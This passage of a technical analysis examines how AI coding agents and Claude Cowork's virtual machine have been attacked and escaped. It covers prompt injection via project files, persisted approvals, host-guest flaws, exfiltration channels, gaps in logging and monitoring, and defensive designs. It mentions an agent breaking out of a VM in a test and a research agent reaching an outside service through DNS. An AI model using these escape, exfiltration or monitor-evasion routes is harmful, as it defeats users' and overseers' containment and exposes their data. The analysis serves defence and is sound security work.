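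The repair barely affects users, since hooks and other project settings still work after a short wait. But any new feature that reads the project during start-up may bring the problem back. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a similar flaw that Manifold Security found in Cursor's command-line agent in July 2026. A downloaded project could run commands before Cursor asked whether the user trusted it, and those commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had explicitly turned it on. Cursor changed this behavior within three days.

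Delaying the settings until the user agrees also doesn't help if they change afterwards. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI for letting a single approval persist. Check Point Research had earlier found that Codex tied trust to a settings file's location rather than its contents. Someone could add a harmless entry and, after the developer approved it, replace it with a malicious command without triggering another approval request. A sandboxed agent can use the same gap because it usually starts writing after the user has trusted the folder.

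An assistant could record the settings the user approved and request approval again after any change. This would catch changes made by a hostile project update or by the agent itself. Teams that often edit their shared settings would see more prompts. Prompting only for changes that affect commands, hooks or permissions would reduce these interruptions, as long as the assistant identified those changes correctly.

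### Whether the sandbox held

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar's researchers never touched the sandbox itself. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* similarly presents the findings as a trust problem rather than a classic escape. Lisichkin writes of the editor-settings flaw in Antigravity that the sandbox "did its job on the agent."

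This is true if the boundary is the process, meaning the running command and anything it starts, because the sandbox then holds as long as that process does only what the rules permit. In the hook and Python findings, as in Antigravity's editor settings, the agent wrote where the product allowed it to, and a different program ran what it wrote.

The claim is false if the boundary includes everything the process can influence. A developer turns on a sandbox to keep injected instructions away from credentials and other files. If those instructions end up controlling a program that reads the credentials, the developer doesn't care that the program was the editor. Cohen and colleagues define the boundary this way, and their definition is better for judging whether data is safe.

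Even by the narrower standard, "held" does not describe every case. In Antigravity's Seatbelt finding, the code escaped through gaps in the sandbox itself. The Codex command never entered the sandbox, so the sandbox was never tested. In the Docker finding, the sandboxed command contacted the service directly, which the rules allowed. Cursor's and Claude Code's sandboxes failed to block the writes that made the attacks possible, although each had a rule meant to do so. Cursor's Git rule covered only one location, and Claude Code's settings rule was absent when the settings file did not exist.

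Another Cursor flaw was a plain failure of the process boundary. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder it runs in, but the agent could choose that folder. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) explains that a malicious agent could pick a sensitive location outside the workspace and write files there. Fogel describes a similar 2025 flaw in Codex, where the model could also help set the limits of its own sandbox.

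Cursor could fix the working-directory flaw by calculating the permitted folders without relying on the agent. No similar change would have fixed the Python flaw, because the extension would still have run the altered program even if the sandbox had enforced its file rules perfectly.

### Repairs and their cost to normal automation

The simplest fix is to stop the agent from writing any file that can make another program run a command. Cursor, Claude Code and Codex all protect some files this way. This works immediately and doesn't require changes to other software, but developers often want an assistant to edit these files. Creating a Python environment is a normal first step in getting a project's tests to run, and people like to delegate chores such as setting up editor tasks or Git hooks. If the agent has to ask each time, the sandbox loses some of its advantage over permission prompts.

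Protecting files by name will also remain incomplete, as the Git and Python findings show. Complete protection is hardest for command-line assistants such as Codex and Claude Code, because their makers don't control which editor or extensions a developer uses and would have to know about every program that might act on a project file.

Changing the program that reads the files addresses the cause more directly. An editor can stop running project commands automatically, or show the exact command and its source file before asking for permission to run it. Cursor's maker can do this for Cursor's own hooks and bundled extensions. The drawback is that a project no longer works immediately when opened. The developer may have to select a Python environment by hand or confirm that a new Git project is safe.

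Another option is to run these helpers under the same restrictions as the agent. Cohen recommends this for hooks, because a command shouldn't gain extra rights just because it's in a settings file. A hook that formats code would probably work as before, but one that sends a notification or uses a company's deployment system might not. Developers would then have to grant exceptions, and each exception could also let the agent reach the same tool.

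Cohen and colleagues also want products to distinguish files the user created from files that came with the project or that the agent wrote. An editor could then run a developer's own tasks without asking and hold back only those the agent had created or edited, which would preserve more automation than a general ban. But the record of each file's origin would have to stay accurate when files are copied, renamed or edited by several people, and every program that runs project files would have to check it.

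Kalendarov and colleagues advise users to run the assistant in a container or virtual machine they control, with no access to sensitive folders on the host. This protects the host better if the editor's helpers and Git commands also run inside that environment. If the developer opens the same folder in an ordinary editor on the host, that editor can still load the dangerous files. The developer can avoid this by giving the assistant a separate copy and reviewing the changes before copying them back, as long as the review covers settings and hidden files as well as the requested code.

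## Flaws in the links between the virtual machine and the host

To be of much use to an assistant, a virtual machine has to exchange files and instructions with the host. In the expense-report example, the totalling program runs in Cowork's guest but the receipts are on the host, so the two systems must share a folder. Claude Desktop, the application that contains Cowork, has to start the guest from a disk image, a file that holds the guest's whole operating system. It then has to specify which program the guest runs, under which account, and which domains the program can access. If the user sends the request from a phone, the application also has to accept commands from outside the computer.

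In 2026, researchers reported flaws in each of these links in Anthropic's products, and a related flaw in Codex. The attacks used openings that the developers had created on purpose but had not secured well enough, and none broke through a hypervisor.

Hypervisors can fail too. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a test in which Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits challenged an AI agent running GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine. The agent succeeded three times in about 12 hours, the last time on a fully updated host. The test used QEMU and KVM, which are common on Linux, rather than the Apple and Microsoft hypervisors that Cowork uses. Anthropic says its hypervisors have been dependable so far, but most of them have not faced a test as hard as an agent that can find new flaws by itself.

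### A file share wider than the connected folder

On a Mac, the local form of Cowork shares files with its virtual machine through VirtioFS, which lets a guest open files on the host. The user connects one folder, and the programs in a session are supposed to have access only to that folder. On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that the underlying share was much wider. According to The Next Web, it gave read and write access to the Mac's file system, and only root in the guest was meant to be able to use it.

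The researchers' attack, which they named SharedRoot, combined the wide share with CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel flaw that let code in the guest go from the session's restricted account to root. As root, the code could reach anything on the Mac that the logged-in user could, including cloud credentials and SSH keys. In the demonstration, the researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without a permission prompt.

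The user's rights on the Mac still limited access. Root access in the guest does not give administrator rights on the host, so other people's files should have stayed out of reach. macOS also encrypts the passwords in its keychain, so opening the keychain file would not by itself reveal them. Many developer tools, however, keep their keys in ordinary files.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that apart from the workspace and Claude's settings folder, "nothing else on the host is visible" from the virtual machine. That seems to have been true for the session's account but not for root. Two isolation mechanisms keep working after an agent gains root, but the limit to connected folders evidently wasn't one of them on the Mac that Accomplish AI tested.

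The hypervisor worked as Anthropic had configured it, because the host had made the files available. This was still a sandbox escape, because code confined to the guest could change files outside the workspace. Write access is at least as serious as read access here, because the host runs commands from some of the user's files at login or when a terminal opens. Changing those files can therefore have the same result as the escapes through project files.

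Accomplish AI, the company that found the flaw, estimates that about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally could have been attacked before Anthropic's update. *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, found no confirmed use of the attack outside the researchers' own test. The researchers did not name the affected versions of Claude Desktop or establish whether the attack works on Windows.

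The kernel flaw's severity scores may understate the risk it posed to Cowork. The Linux kernel's developers rate it 7.8 out of 10 and Ubuntu rates it 6.7, a difference SOCRadar attributes to their assumptions about what an attacker needs beforehand. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which is an obstacle on most computers. In Cowork, the model routinely writes and runs code, often after reading documents from strangers, so a successful prompt injection could give an attacker that ability.

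Updating the guest's kernel closes this route to root, but the Linux kernel is large, and another flaw of the same kind would expose the same files on the host. SOCRadar considers the wide share the most consequential part of the attack and recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, as read-only where possible. Root in the guest would then give no access to other files on the host. Anthropic may have chosen a single wide share so that the application could make a newly connected folder available during a task without reconfiguring the virtual machine.

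The Next Web reported in July that Anthropic had closed the report without a direct fix. Cloud sessions avoid the problem because they don't use the local virtual machine. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that some desktop users can still run new tasks locally, but those with the newer version, which merges chat and Cowork, cannot.

The Next Web advises people who keep using local sessions to restrict what the guest's accounts can do and how the guest shares files. Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, few of whom could make those changes. SOCRadar offers simpler advice, which is to prefer cloud sessions and avoid running Cowork locally on a computer that holds sensitive keys. It also suggests that companies watch for changes to files outside the connected folders during local sessions. The host's security software can detect these changes, but an attacker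 who only reads a key may leave much less evidence.

### A control service that accepted dangerous settings

On Windows, a background service on the host passes Claude Desktop's commands into Cowork's virtual machine. Inside the virtual machine, each session's restricted account and system-call limits form a second sandbox.

SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports on an attack that the security company Armadin published on 1 July 2026. Armadin bypassed a check that was supposed to make a service accept requests only from Anthropic's own software. The service then passed on two settings without examining them. One could give a command root access in the guest, and the other could remove the command's domain limits. Using both, Armadin's code left the inner sandbox and sent a system file from the guest to an outside server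 that the default rules block.

The attack began with code already running on the Windows host and moved into the guest virtual machine. The "full sandbox escape" was from the inner sandbox into what SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) calls "the wider virtual machine", not from the virtual machine onto the host.

The direction of an attack determines how much the attacker gains. In SharedRoot, a hostile instruction in a document could lead to the theft of files that the session was not supposed to access. Armadin's attacker could already run programs on the host, and could probably read the user's files and send them over the ordinary network connection without using Cowork. Anthropic declined to treat the report as a security issue because the attack requires that access.

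An attacker on the host could still use the guest as a hiding place. A company's security software may detect an unfamiliar program that opens many files and contacts a strange server, but it can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine. Armadin points out that local virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and that installing them on nontechnical staff's computers creates gaps in what security teams can see. Armadin sells simulated attacks, so it benefits from such worries, but Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its guidance.

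Prompt injection alone probably could not have triggered this flaw. Hidden text can influence which commands the model asks Cowork to run, but Claude Desktop fills in the account and the domain limits. An attacker would first need another way onto the host, such as through the project files that editors and Git act on, and would then have little need for the virtual machine.

The service is otherwise well placed to enforce restrictions because it runs on the host, where code in the guest can't alter it. But it took its rules from whoever sent the request and relied on each connecting program to respect the boundary between sessions. A safer service would choose the account itself, take the allowed domains from the user's or administrator's settings, and refuse any request to change either. Claude Desktop might then need another way to resume a session under an existing account, but the service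 would not have to trust the program making the request.

Armadin confirmed the attack in version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop, and SiliconANGLE mentions no fix. Anthropic's current support guide includes instructions for restarting the service, so local sessions on Windows evidently still depend on it. Armadin recommends that companies that don't need Cowork uninstall Claude Desktop, because doing so also removes the service.

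Another flaw in the same service did give an attacker more power on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail* explains that the service ran with the highest Windows privileges and created files in a folder without checking whether the folder redirected somewhere else. An attacker who already had an ordinary account on the host could therefore make the service create a file in a protected location, and might use this to gain higher rights. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.3834.0, but the fix did not stop Armadin's attack, which worked in a later version.

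### A disk image checked only once

On a Mac, Claude Desktop keeps the virtual machine's disk image in the user's own library folder, where any program running under the user's account can change it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from a group of security researchers, reports that the application verified the image when downloading it, but before starting the virtual machine checked only that the image existed and that a separate label showed the expected version. An altered image with the original label therefore passed. In a test on 13 April 2026, Claude Desktop started a changed image without reporting an error or downloading a clean copy.

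The label check could catch an outdated image, which is probably what Anthropic designed it for, but it could not detect tampering because the label recorded only the file's intended version, not its contents.

Like Armadin's attack, this one goes from the host into the guest. The attacker needs to run code as the user but doesn't need administrator rights on the Mac. The altered image then gives them control of the guest each time it starts, until an update replaces the image. The attacker's code can read and change the folders the user connects, and may obtain login tokens the user has approved for Cowork. AHA! gives the example of a compromised software package that changes the image once and then waits for the user to open Cowork. The attacker could send the stolen data to destinations the network policy permits, without having to defeat the filter.

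AHA! rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10. This seems high for an attacker who could already open the user's files directly, but the attack is hidden from the host's security software and can outlast the original malware. A security team that removed a malicious package from the Mac but kept Cowork's disk image would leave the attacker's code in the image.

Among other repairs, AHA! proposes computing a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if any part of a file changes) before every start and comparing it with the expected one. It suggests storing the expected hash in the existing label. But any program running as the user can rewrite that label, so an attacker who changed the file could change the expected hash to match. Anthropic would do better to put the expected hash inside the signed application.

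Reading a whole operating system image before each start also takes time. AHA! lists dm-verity, a Linux feature that can check each part of a disk as the guest reads it, which would avoid most of the delay. The guest couldn't write to the verified disk, so Anthropic would have to store changes in a separate layer. Moving the image to a folder that ordinary programs can't modify would be simpler, but installing an update might then require an administrator's password.

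It's unclear whether Anthropic has made any of these changes. AHA! reported the flaw on 3 May 2026 and had received no response when it published the advisory on 23 June. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* lists versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 as confirmed vulnerable. The security company Rapid7 advises users to upgrade beyond 1.2278.0 but cites no notice from Anthropic, so its advice may be based only on where the confirmed range ends. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, recorded no known attacks as of 5 November.

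### Commands from other devices and other users

Claude Dispatch lets a user send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Pluto Security found that each message passes through Anthropic's servers to a component on the user's computer, which starts a session to carry out the task. *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's November 2026 report for Forever Security, showed that a browser extension with permission to control the claude.ai website could send tasks as the user and approve the resulting prompts. This let the extension run code on the computer, or on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but on 4 November Weizman described the flaw as still exploitable.

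Retiring Dispatch would remove only one such route. Weizman says that Cowork sessions and Claude Code's Remote Control feature allow the same attack because they accept a logged-in web session as evidence that the user gave the command. The permission checks in Claude Desktop are little help if the extension can also click the approval button. Someone would have to confirm risky actions on the computer itself. That would stop an extension in a browser on another device, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of sending work from a phone.

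According to Anthropic, administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can reduce this risk for cloud sessions by requiring enrolled devices and a recent sign-in. This should block commands from an employee's home computer if the company hasn't enrolled it, but not from a malicious extension on an enrolled laptop. It also wouldn't cover an employee signing in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a case that particularly worries Weizman. The network header that limits Enterprise customers to their own organisation's accounts should help there, as long as the laptop's traffic passes through the company's proxy.

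Codex's Windows sandbox has no virtual machine, but its main program must communicate with a helper that runs commands under a restricted account. Cymulate reported in November 2026 that any account on the same computer could connect to the channels between them. Another user could pose as the helper and return false output containing instructions for the model. In Cymulate's demonstration, Codex followed those instructions and sent the victim's OpenAI login tokens to the attacker through another local channel. The theft did not use a network, so an egress control would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 24 April 2026 by restricting the channels to the sandbox's account and verifying the program that connects.

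The Codex flaw mattered only on Windows computers with several users, such as shared build servers. It shows that confining a command is not enough if the assistant accepts the command's results from anyone, because the model bases its next action partly on them.

### Where each attack begins

The attacker's starting point in the table is what they need before the flaw becomes useful.

| Case | Where the attacker starts | Link that failed | What the attacker gains | Did the attack remove egress limits? |
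|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedRoot, Cowork on Mac | Code in the guest | Shared files | Read and write access to the user's files on the host | Not directly |
| Armadin's attack, Cowork on Windows | Code on the host | Control service | Root in the guest, out of sight of the host's security software | Yes, in the guest |
| CVE-2026-7574, Cowork on Mac | Code on the host, running as the user | Disk image | Lasting control of the guest and access to connected folders | Not directly |
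| Dispatch flaw, Claude Desktop | A browser extension, possibly on another computer | Remote commands | Code running on the user's computer | Not reported |
| Codex flaw on Windows | Another user's account on the same computer | Local channel to the sandbox | The victim's OpenAI login tokens and control of what Codex reads | No; the data left through a local channel |

SharedRoot is the most worrying of these flaws for someone who uses Cowork to read documents from strangers, because an attack could start from one of those documents. It is also the only Cowork case in which code in the guest reached the host. The Armadin and disk-image attacks matter more to a company's security team, which has to assume that malware will sometimes get onto a laptop and wants to find it quickly.

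Severity scores don't show this difference well. The disk-image flaw scores 8.7, while SharedRoot has no CVE of its own and therefore no score. The ratings of 6.7 and 7.8 apply only to the Linux kernel flaw and don't account for the wide file share that let root in the guest access the Mac. A company that prioritizes repairs by CVE score would rank the disk-image flaw well ahead of SharedRoot, or miss SharedRoot altogether.

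An attack can also cross from the host to the guest and later back. Malware on the host can change Cowork's disk image, and its code in the guest may remain after the host has been cleaned. If that guest also has the wide share that Accomplish AI found, the remaining code could reach the user's other files again. After malware has run on a Mac with local Cowork, the security team should replace the disk image as well as clean the host. It should also change any credentials the user had stored in files, as SOCRadar advises when a vulnerable session may have exposed them.

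## Which exfiltration controls survive an escape

A control protects data only while an attacker can't alter, bypass or feed false information to the code that enforces it. Cowork's token check, which stops session code from uploading files to a stranger's Anthropic account, runs inside the guest, so an attacker who became root there could probably switch it off. That attacker couldn't switch off the same check if it ran on the host, but one who could run code on the host and connect to the internet without going through the check could still get data out.

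The damage from an escape depends on which enforcement points the attacker has bypassed, and these can differ between files and between network routes.

### Counting exposure

To steal a file, an attacker has to read it and send it somewhere. One way to compare failures is to count every pairing of a file the attacker can read with a channel that could carry that file to them. The count is zero if the attacker can't read any files or has no channel to send them through.

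An egress bypass gives sandboxed code more ways to send data out. When Claude Code's proxy misread hostnames, for example, sandboxed code could reach more servers but couldn't read any more files. A wider file share exposes more data instead. The share behind SharedRoot let root in the guest read files outside the connected folder, but it opened no new route to the internet. Code on the host can both read more files and reach more servers, because it has the user's file access and the computer's ordinary network connection.

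The ability to read data and the ability to send it form a pair only if the same code has both, or if the code that reads can pass data to the code that sends.

### A workspace of 40 files

Suppose an accountant uses a hypothetical assistant similar to the local version of Cowork. The workspace holds 40 client files, and five files elsewhere on the computer hold credentials for email and cloud storage. Sandboxed code may contact only two domains, the model provider's API and a public package registry where anyone can publish. A proxy on the host enforces this limit, and a token check inside the guest rejects API requests made with anyone else's account. The accountant has turned off connectors, web tools and browser control, and no company firewall stands between the computer and the internet.

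Hidden instructions in a client file could make the assistant publish any of the 40 files to the registry. The token check blocks a second route through the API, which cuts the possible combinations of file and route from 80 to 40, but every file can still leave through the registry.

The table gives the count for each of four positions an attacker might hold and shows whether each control still works there. All other servers on the internet count as one channel.

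| | Influence over the model only | Code in the sandbox | Administrator in the guest | Code on the host as the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable files | 40 | 40 | 40, or 45 with a wide share | 45 |
| Channels to the attacker | Registry | Registry | Registry, API | Registry, API, any other server |
| Pairs | 40 | 40 | 80, or 90 with a wide share | 135 |
| Hostname proxy on the host | Holds | Holds | Holds | Avoidable |
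| Token check in the guest | Holds | Holds | Can be switched off | Avoidable |
| System-call filter in the guest | Holds | Holds | Can be switched off | Does not apply |
| File share limited to the workspace | Holds | Holds | Holds if the host sets the limit | Does not apply |
| Hypervisor | Holds | Holds | Holds | Does not apply |
| Company firewall, if there is one | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds for what it blocks |
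| Credentials kept outside the guest | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable unless the share is wide | Readable if in ordinary files |

The first two positions have the same count because the same limits apply to any command the assistant runs, but they differ in how much the attacker depends on the model. An attacker who can only influence the model needs it to carry out each step, so the model's training, a classifier or the user's refusal may still stop the theft. Once the attacker's own code is running, its later actions don't pass through the model.

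An administrator in the guest can switch off the token check, which reopens the API. The system-call filter is also lost. Pluto Security found that in Cowork this filter stops session code from opening its own network connections, so the code has to use the proxy. Without the filter, the code could try to connect directly, and only controls outside the guest could stop it.

An attacker can reach the host without breaking the hypervisor, for example through a project file that an editor runs. The hypervisor then provides no protection, even though it still works correctly.

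The counts don't measure harm. One stolen credential may open thousands of files in cloud storage, so the five extra files could easily be worth more than the other 40. An attacker also needs only one channel, so closing channels may achieve little until the last one is closed. If the accountant replaced the public registry with a private copy, the first two positions would have no pairs. An administrator in the guest would still have at least 40, because the API would be open again.

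A firewall on separate equipment is the only control in the table that can still restrict code on the host. But its rules have to allow everything the accountant does, including ordinary web browsing. It probably can't apply stricter rules to the assistant, because the proxy's traffic leaves from the same computer as the browser's. If the firewall allows webmail, code on the host can send files by webmail.

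### Cowork's two outer mechanisms

Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. The two outside the guest's kernel matter most in the third column of the table. The hypervisor is presumably one, and the domain filter may be the other, but sources conflict on where the filter runs. Pluto Security found it on the host, whereas Anthropic describes the virtual machine as enforcing its own egress filtering. If the filter is in the guest, an attacker with root access there might be able to send data to any server.

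A filter outside the guest also needs rules that untrusted programs can't change, as the Armadin chain showed on Windows.

Pluto Security found little to slow an attacker who becomes root inside Cowork's guest. The main service runs as root with several standard restrictions turned off, and the guest's firewall has no rules. Pluto concluded that the virtual machine itself is the security boundary. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the same approach in Docker's agent sandboxes, where the agent can use administrator rights and only the hypervisor protects the host.

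This is a sensible way to protect the host, but it makes the guest a poor place for a channel's only control. On Anthropic's Team plan, the token check seems to be the only barrier to uploads from local sessions to another Anthropic account. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that Team customers can't use the network header that Enterprise customers use to restrict accounts.

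In May 2026, Anthropic stated that its hypervisors had held. That August, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* warned that an ordinary virtual machine may no longer contain the most capable agents. It recommended minimal virtualisation software, least privilege, logging and active monitoring. If the hypervisor failed, the accountant's attacker would fall under the last column, with 135 pairs.

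### What security staff can see

Endpoint security software on staff computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. In the example, it might detect an unfamiliar program on the host opening the five credential files, but it couldn't detect code inside the virtual machine packing 40 client files into a package.

The available logs have improved since mid-2026. In June, Anthropic told administrators that Cowork activity did not appear in its audit logs, its data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their staff's Claude use. In August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers can now retrieve a transcript of each Cowork session, with its prompts, responses and tool activity, along with the user's identity and timestamps. Harmonic Security dates general availability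 to 26 August.

Harmonic reported in September that the exportable audit log still contained no Cowork events. It also found that the Compliance API is unavailable to companies that use another provider's model service, and that the API captures no local sessions for organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

The API's activity feed, a separate record of who did what and when, doesn't include prompts or responses. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its API FAQ, states that the feed shows events within a minute and keeps them for six years, but excludes anything from before a company first enabled the API. Harmonic therefore advises companies to enable the API even if they have not yet allowed Cowork.

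Team and Enterprise customers can also export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs to monitoring systems. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of prompts, tool calls, connected folders and approval decisions, and recommends it for security monitoring. In May the company had said that its exports let customers retrieve events afterwards but were not the same as live monitoring.

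Current versions send only metadata by default. An administrator can see that a tool ran, how long it took and whether the user approved it, but not the text of the command or the files it opened. A company can turn on fuller capture for sessions started in the desktop application, but it then has to protect a second copy of its prompts and file paths. Sessions started on the web or a phone and scheduled tasks in the cloud always send only metadata.

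Anthropic says the exporter for local sessions runs on the user's computer. This keeps it away from code in the guest, but an attacker on the host could presumably stop it or feed it false events. Cowork may also add the address of the company's log collector to a session's allowlist so that events can get through. If the collector belongs to a hosted logging service whose customers share a hostname, that entry could give hostile code another way to send data out.

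Even a complete log may not reveal a theft. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log records a successful, authorised request. Investigators can use the log to help work out what data left, but only after someone suspects the request.

Logs can also add to what an attacker can steal. During Cowork's research preview, Pluto Security found full tool histories in files that any program on the Mac could read. Some of these files remained after the user deleted the session. Even if the accountant removed a client's records from the workspace, code on the host might still be able to read their text in the logs.

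### Filtering outside the guest

The most direct way to limit an administrator in the guest is to put the network filter outside the guest. In Docker's sandboxes, all outbound TCP traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which code in the guest can't reconfigure, whatever rights it gains there. The name-lookup service follows the same policy, and UDP is off by default.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a stricter open-source design for Linux. Each job runs in its own small virtual machine, which has no network card and only one communication device, connected to a program on the host. User commands go in through this device, and connections, model requests and finished work come out through it. A separate program, the signer, decides whether to allow each command, connection and file change, and signs a record of each decision. If the signer stops responding, the system refuses new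 commands and connections.

Code in the virtual machine can't make DNS queries. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box instead looks up names on the host, refuses private addresses and connects to the address it has checked. A request for an unlisted server waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and nothing inside the virtual machine can do so.

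All 13 scripted tests of the whole system passed in 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the machine. They covered cases such as an unlisted server and an attempt to put a secret in the wrong part of a request. Ghosh also ran 15 tests that fed malformed input to individual components, which exposed nine flaws, all since fixed. A recorded demonstration produced 102 signed records that anyone can check for later changes.

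These results show that the controls work in the cases Ghosh scripted. No one has yet tested Tracekit Box with a capable agent trying to get out, and Ghosh has not measured how much it slows ordinary work. The signed records don't cover each process that a command starts inside the machine. The filter restricts which servers the agent can contact but not what it sends them, so data could still leave through the accountant's public registry. Ghosh gives the example of a public service for modules in the programming language Go, which fetches them from whatever server the request names and could therefore relay data to an attacker.

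Companies can instead filter traffic on their own network, but their firewall has to block direct connections, or hostile code can bypass the company proxy. Configuring the assistant to use the proxy is not enough. Anthropic notes in its guidance for US government agencies that where the proxy settings don't reach Cowork's sandbox, as on Linux, commands connect directly. A laptop outside the office also loses this protection unless it always connects through the company's network.

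### Narrower file shares

If the accountant copied the five files needed for a task into a new folder and connected only that folder, the number of pairs would fall from 40 to five. But the accountant would have to choose the files beforehand, and the assistant couldn't find a relevant document that nobody had thought to include.

The host has to enforce the limit, because root in the guest can override the guest's account permissions, as in SharedRoot. A connected folder can also give the agent access to files outside it. Docker warns about hard links, which give one file several names. If one of those names is in the workspace, the agent can read and change the file even if another is in a private folder.

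Making a folder read-only stops an agent from damaging files but not from stealing their contents. In Docker's clone mode, the agent can read the user's Git project but can change only its own copy inside the virtual machine. This guards against many of the escapes through project files, such as planting a Git hook in the original. But the agent can still read everything in the project folder, including credential files that Git ignores. Tracekit Box leaves recognised types of credential file out of the copy it gives the agent.

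Tracekit Box also returns the agent's changes as a patch, a list of edits to apply to the user's files. The signer must approve every file before the system writes any of them. Changes to files that control later automation, such as editor tasks, need an extra setting from the user. This requires more review than a shared folder, where edits appear immediately. If writing fails partway, the system lists the files it has changed but doesn't restore them.

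### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds a password or key to approved requests. Claude Code's proxy does this with masked credentials. Anthropic's cloud sessions also keep connector tokens outside the sandbox, and the session tokens inside it expire within hours.

Prasakis built SideKernel around such a broker. It runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine on a Mac, and a proxy on the host adds the Claude login to each request. The credentials enter the virtual machine only if the user first logs in there, and SideKernel then moves them to the Mac's keychain. A network switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API, and the user must approve turning the network back on. The Cowork upload went through that same API domain, so the switch would stop that kind of theft only if the proxy also rejected other accounts'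 keys.

SideKernel and Docker's sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests for convenience features, such as keeping installed packages after a restart. Three other products passed 12 each. Prasakis designed and ran the tests, which don't measure resistance to attack. SideKernel has had no formal security review and doesn't log what the agent does.

For convenience, SideKernel shares the current folder with write access and automatically makes the guest's network services available on the host. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could offer the host a harmful service this way. His survey found that people avoid sandboxes partly because of the effort, so accepting some of this risk may protect more people than a stricter product they wouldn't use. But the risk makes SideKernel a weaker choice for someone who expects hostile code.

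A broker protects a secret from theft but doesn't prevent every misuse of it. By default, Docker's sandboxes give code access to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds keys for logging in to other computers. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can have the agent use them to log in or sign something. In the accountant's case, hostile code could use a cloud storage broker to download every client's records without ever seeing the password.

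The broker should therefore restrict where and how code can use each credential. Tracekit Box sends a secret only to named servers and only in one specified header. Even so, one of the nine flaws Ghosh found could have sent a real secret to the wrong server. Credential masking in Claude Code carries the same risk.

### Separate stages for reading and sending

The other controls remove files or channels. Splitting work into separate stages can leave both in place but stop the same code from using them together. If one stage can read 40 files but has no network access, and another can reach two domains but has no files, neither stage has both a file and a channel for sending it out.

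Wang and Zheng's Linux sandbox, Sandlock, gives each stage of a pipeline its own file and network permissions and connects the stages with pipes, which carry one program's output to the next. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a stage can read. A supervisor outside the confined process handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which server it tries to contact. Sandlock looks up each allowed hostname once at the start and keeps that address, so an attacker can't change it later, but wildcard entries don't work.

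Sandlock's main attraction is speed. It added about five milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, within normal variation, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed. Rules for particular servers add more overhead, about 35 microseconds for a small network exchange, but this hardly matters to an agent that waits a second or more for a model's reply.

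Sandlock also passed all ten checks of whether it allowed and refused the right actions. In one, a stage without permission to open a private folder could not read it, even though another stage could. Like Ghosh's tests, these checks were scripted. Sandlock relies on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng say it is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. They recommend using a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

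Data can also leak through the pipe between stages. If the accountant's first stage reads client files and passes monthly totals to a second stage that uploads them, hostile instructions in a file could make the first stage pass on names and account numbers instead. The second stage would then upload them, even though it has no permission to open client files. Limiting the pipe to a few numbers in a fixed format would greatly reduce what an attacker could send, but someone has to design that format for each task, so this approach works better for a company's monthly report than for the varied requests people usually make of an assistant.

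### Running the work in the cloud

A cloud session moves the sandbox off the user's computer. If hostile code gains root in the sandbox, the accountant's five credential files aren't on a shared disk for it to read, because the desktop application supplies files only from connected folders. The sandbox also can't connect to private addresses, so an attacker can't easily use it to reach the company's network. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep access.

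The 40 client files can still leave through any allowed channel once the session has fetched them. Anthropic's servers also process the files and save the session's work to the user's account, so the accountant has to trust Anthropic with more data for longer.

A company also loses some of its own controls, because its endpoint software can't see the cloud sandbox and the sandbox's traffic doesn't pass through the office firewall. Harmonic Security warns that policies set on company devices don't apply to cloud sessions, although Anthropic says they still govern anything a session reaches through the desktop application. Scheduled tasks can run in the cloud while the laptop is closed, so a document with hidden instructions could affect the same task repeatedly with nobody watching.

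The better choice depends on which data the accountant most needs to protect. A cloud session removes much of the risk to credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. A local virtual machine with a narrow file share and a filter on the host may protect the client files better, especially if the accountant can do without the public registry.

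## Which reports vendors accept as vulnerabilities

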